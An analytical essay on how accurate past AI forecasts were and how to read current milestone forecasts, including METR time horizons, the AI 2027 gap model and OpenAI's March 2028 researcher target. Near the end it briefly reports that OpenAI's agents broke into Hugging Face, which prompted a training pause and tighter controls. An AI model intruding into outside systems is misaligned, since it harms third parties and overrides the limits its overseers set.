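Of the three explanations, hidden subproblems has the strongest evidence, since later documents describe work that the forecasts had ignored. But we can't separate it from optimism, because leaving out work that Shannon had already pointed to is one way of being optimistic. To separate them, we'd need a dated forecast that listed the steps and estimated how long each would take. Steps that took longer than estimated would suggest optimism, while a late project whose listed steps took about as long as estimated would suggest missing steps. None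 of the four statements has such a list, so we can't tell whether these researchers would have done better by writing one.

### Were the famous forecasts typical?

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

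The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes a fifty-year prediction made in 1972. Short predictions will always make up most of a list like this. No prediction could have succeeded either, because nobody claimed that human-level AI had arrived.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, because of a spreadsheet mistake, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority as if it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

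AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the dataset with 65 predictions. Six from before 1980 all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the dataset's median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so by chance about 1.6% of the time. This calculation assumes the predictions were independent, but the result is still some evidence that the earliest published forecasts were unusually optimistic.

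People who publish a date may be more optimistic than their colleagues, though. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. The earliest survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence:

| Expected time from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
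| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes the median answer to be fifty years, or 2022. She notes that the survey seems to have offered only five options, so some people who meant 35 years may have chosen fifty. Either way, most respondents were far more cautious than Simon and Newell. The survey had 63 answers to this question, while the original dataset had only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

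By 1972 these scientists had seen 15 years of slow progress since Simon's speech, so the survey can't show what the field believed in 1957. According to Muehlhauser, most early AI papers contained nothing about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Some sceptics may have had less reason to write about it.

People also remember the boldest forecasts best, and sometimes in an exaggerated form:

- A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied having said it, and the article got other basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.
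- Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as some manual work and face-to-face services.
- The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, also in 1960, cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He added that the wait after people learned to work closely with computers might be "10 or 500" years. People quote this much less often.

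### A correction factor for AI dates

We would multiply AI timelines by 4 based on the chess forecast, and by at least 2 based on Minsky's if the problem is still unsolved. For the 1972 survey, the factor would be only about 1.1 if the median answer was fifty years and we count human-level AI as having arrived in 2026. Multiplying that median by 4 would have moved the predicted date from 2022 to 2172. The factor therefore depends mostly on which forecasts we choose and what we count as success.

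Lengthening every forecast by the same factor worsens the ones that were already too long. Levermore (2023) checked the milestones in a 2016 survey of AI experts and judged that progress had been faster than the experts had predicted in text generation and coding, but slower in game playing and robotics. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts in general, partly because many were too imprecise to score.

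The early record does support a narrower warning that forecasts are probably too early when they are based on a few working programs and don't list what remains to be done. Simon and Newell made their ten-year forecast this way. The record is too limited to show how much too early such forecasts are.

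## How should current AI milestone forecasts be read?

The argument that forecasts run late applies mainly to AI forecasts that add up steps or give a most likely date. It applies less to forecasts that extend a trend, and hardly at all to those that start from near ignorance. AI systems have recently reached some milestones years before the median forecast, but they are taking over real research work much more slowly than their benchmark results suggest. There is no good case for moving every AI date later by the same amount, so a reader has to check how the forecaster arrived at each one.

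### Five ways to get a date

| Method | Example | How the date could be too early |
|---|---|---|
| List the gaps between today's AI and the milestone | The 2025 timelines model behind AI 2027 | A gap is missing from the list |
| Extend a trend | METR's time horizons | The trend slows, or the milestone needs more than it measures |
| Start from near ignorance | Davidson's semi-informative priors | The assumed chance of early success is too high |
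| Ask a panel | Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus | The panellists share a mistake |
| Announce a target | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | The date is a hope |

Tom Davidson published his semi-informative priors with Open Philanthropy in 2021. He treated each year of AI research as a trial that could produce human-level AI. If the chance in the first year is 1/m, the chance in the next year after n failures is

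1/(m + n).

With m = 2, this is Laplace's rule, which Sempere used for conjectures. If m is 300 and the trials began in 1956, the chance of success between 2021 and 2036 is about 4%. Davidson's central estimate was 8%, because he also considered versions in which the number of trials grows with researchers or computing power. The method doesn't divide the problem into steps, so a forecaster can't forget one. But it ignores nearly everything AI systems have done since, so it's mostly useful as a starting point.

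Forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires an AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version.

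### Extending METR's trend

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an AI system succeeds a given share of the time (usually 50% or 80%). If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it reaches H after

d · log₂(H/h) months.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses this method to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has research engineers. The forecast starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

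They disagreed about H. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months of work would be enough, while Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. They also allowed for doublings that get steadily faster or slower. The table applies the formula to their numbers, leaving out their other adjustments, such as AI speeding up its own development:

| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% faster than the last | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower than the last |
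|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | August 2027 | December 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 10 years | April 2028 | April 2031 | Early 2039 |

The dates differ by more than eleven years, although none of them involves a missing step. In the first column, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whatever H is. Lifland gave such an accelerating trend a 45% chance.

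The trend has since been faster than their central assumption. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. That is four doublings in about 14 months, or 3.5 months each. But forecasts of an even faster rise have failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. The horizon didn't reach that length, and he described progress that year as only somewhat faster than before.

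### The gaps in the AI 2027 model

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. In it, a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 and AI then takes over AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model for that date is a decomposition-based estimate. It starts when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people attempt for up to eight hours, and then lists what such a system would still lack. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

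| Gap | Lifland, median (80% range) | FutureSearch, median |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2 to 144) | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 14.7 |

The model simulates the total instead of adding Lifland's medians, which sum to 42.5 months. The simulation uses a correlation of 0.7 between the sizes of the gaps. By my calculation, these ranges give a median total of roughly 50 months, so adding the medians would have made the total 15% to 20% too short.

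It also allows time for unlisted work under "other gaps", which make up 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's. In the fault-tree experiments, students gave 14% to "other" when the branches they couldn't see deserved nearly half. If Lifland misjudged the unlisted share as badly as they did, his estimate of 42.5 months should have been about 70. We can't tell whether he did, but one objection to the method is that people tend to discover new gaps once AI systems have crossed the first ones. Lifland added more time by moving his overall median from the model's December 2028 to 2030.

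Mistakes in a model can matter as much as the gaps it leaves out. The code overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way, and Lifland and Jurkovic reported in December 2025 that this error had shifted the median by about nine months. That is more than Lifland had allowed for all the unlisted gaps together.

### Was 2027 a mode?

A common criticism of AI 2027 is that a story in which every step takes its most likely time will finish before the overall median, because when step times are skewed, their most likely values don't add up to the most likely total. In Lifland's own forecasts, the median fell well after the most likely year. His April 2025 gap model had a most likely year of 2027 and a median of December 2028. After he revised it in May, 2027 and 2028 were about tied as the most likely year, but the median was March 2030.

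In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began writing. He accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but still thought the detail was worth including.

This is a good answer to the charge that the authors got their date by adding up modes, but it doesn't make 2027 the group's median. When the scenario came out, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, so a reader who took 2027 as the median would have expected the milestone sooner than either of them did.

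### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project replaced its first models in December 2025. The new model forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026 the project could estimate that date from time horizons, company revenue or coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers.

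The uplift method is the simplest. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 that month, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. That gives 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a starting uplift of 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030.

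This method needs no list of gaps, but an obstacle that hasn't slowed engineers yet won't show up in the trend. The forecasters used their judgment to allow for surprises. Lifland set his date later than the model's, though by a smaller margin than in 2025. Brendan Halstead cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because of unknown unknowns. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs, and they admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

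The group has changed its dates in both directions:

| Stated in | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland's gap model | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Lifland's gap model, revised | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
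| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the move from late 2029 to mid-2028. The last two rows are for a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

The group also graded its scenario in August and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, they would take 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario, a smaller overrun than the median of 1.5 for the weapon systems Marshall and Meckling studied.

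### The November update

In a report on 5 November 2026 about an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put the multiplier five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

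If METR is right, the forecasters' model predicted progress that was too slow. The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Most of their simple extrapolations fall between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median forecast was February 2027.

There are several reasons for caution:

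- Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).
- Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that much of the speed-up probably came from faster growth in inputs such as spending. They don't settle how much AI itself contributed.
- OpenAI shows much less acceleration. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on Epoch's index of AI capabilities since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).
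- Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Even people who expect fast progress don't agree on 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's result fitted what the companies had already been reporting, so he isn't sceptical of it.

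### Should every AI date move later?

Some AI milestones have arrived years earlier than forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Adding time for hidden subproblems would have made both forecasts worse. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

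AI can meet a benchmark by any method, so shortcuts that a forecast didn't list still count. Benchmarks are also easier to score than most real work, where progress has been slower. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real research tasks, meaning the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimates were 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

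At 4.5 months per doubling, growing by a factor of 33 takes about 23 months. A forecaster who confused the two horizons would therefore predict milestones about two years too early, even if both horizons grew equally fast. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which would make the delay longer. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to project that difference far ahead.

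Metaculus forecasts have also moved later. In December 2024, the median forecast for the first general AI system was 2031, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In July 2026, it was October 2032, so the expected wait had hardly shrunk in 19 months. The question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics alone could delay the milestone.

A few slow tasks can also hold up AI research. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The work then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it only 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the speed-up couldn't exceed 5. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks in its own research. A forecast of when AI will be able to do *all* of a job therefore depends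 on the part that takes longest to automate, and the average success rate can be a poor guide to that.

### Reading OpenAI's March 2028 target

This reasoning applies to OpenAI's best-known target. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher would be able to set its own research questions.

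On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal and was making "strong progress" towards the second. So it met the first goal on time, but that goal was fairly easy because an intern works under human direction. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention.

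We first need to know whether March 2028 is a mode, a median or a mean. "Plausible" suggests none of them, since a company can call a date plausible if it has a 30% chance of meeting it. If March 2028 is the most likely date, 29 months after the announcement, and the time to reach the milestone is lognormal, then the median time is 29 × e^(σ²) months. That puts the median date in November 2028 if σ is 0.5 and May 2032 if σ is 1.

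The steps aren't independent, because they all depend on the same models and computing power. If the models improve more slowly than expected, writing code, running experiments and judging results will probably all be late. This dependence makes the sum of the step estimates less misleading as a median but makes a very long delay more likely.

Progress on those steps is uneven. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 13% of 4-to-8-hour tasks on their own in March and 35% in October. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, agents will complete about 92% of such tasks in March 2028. A project made of ten such tasks would then have about a 45% chance of finishing without a failure, though an agent that notices a failure could try again.

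This extrapolation is generous in some ways. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. Most of these tasks also don't test whether an AI can choose a good research question. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind two recent models, although some researchers on the newer one had developed ideas with an agent.

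Altman's statement listed no steps and included no extra time for unplanned work, some of which has already appeared. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and moved experiments into a more secure environment. In the week after it tightened the rules for GPT-6 Astra in August, computing for models of that class fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the computing this freed. So the new controls delayed work on the most capable model more than they reduced research overall.

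OpenAI could also reach the target in other ways, because any method would count. A better training method or faster research by the agents themselves could get it there sooner. A rival's success wouldn't meet the target, since Altman was forecasting what OpenAI would have, but OpenAI could learn from it.

The last thing to work out is how the date should move if March 2028 passes without success. With the two lognormals above:

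| Situation | Median if σ = 0.5 | Median if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the announcement | November 2028 | May 2032 |
| No success by March 2028 | July 2029 | October 2033 |
| No success by March 2029 | May 2030 | November 2034 |

The second year without success moves the median ten months later with the narrower distribution and 13 months later with the wider one. Thirteen months is more than the year that passed, so with the wider distribution the expected wait gets longer over time, because the hazard is falling. The AI Futures Project says its own forecasts could similarly become less certain if progress disappoints, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

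The table uses only the fact that the researcher hasn't arrived, but a forecaster will know more. She should expect a shorter wait than the table gives if unaided success on day-long tasks is near 90% by March 2028 and agents have begun to choose useful questions, and a longer one if the success rates have stalled or people still choose all the questions.
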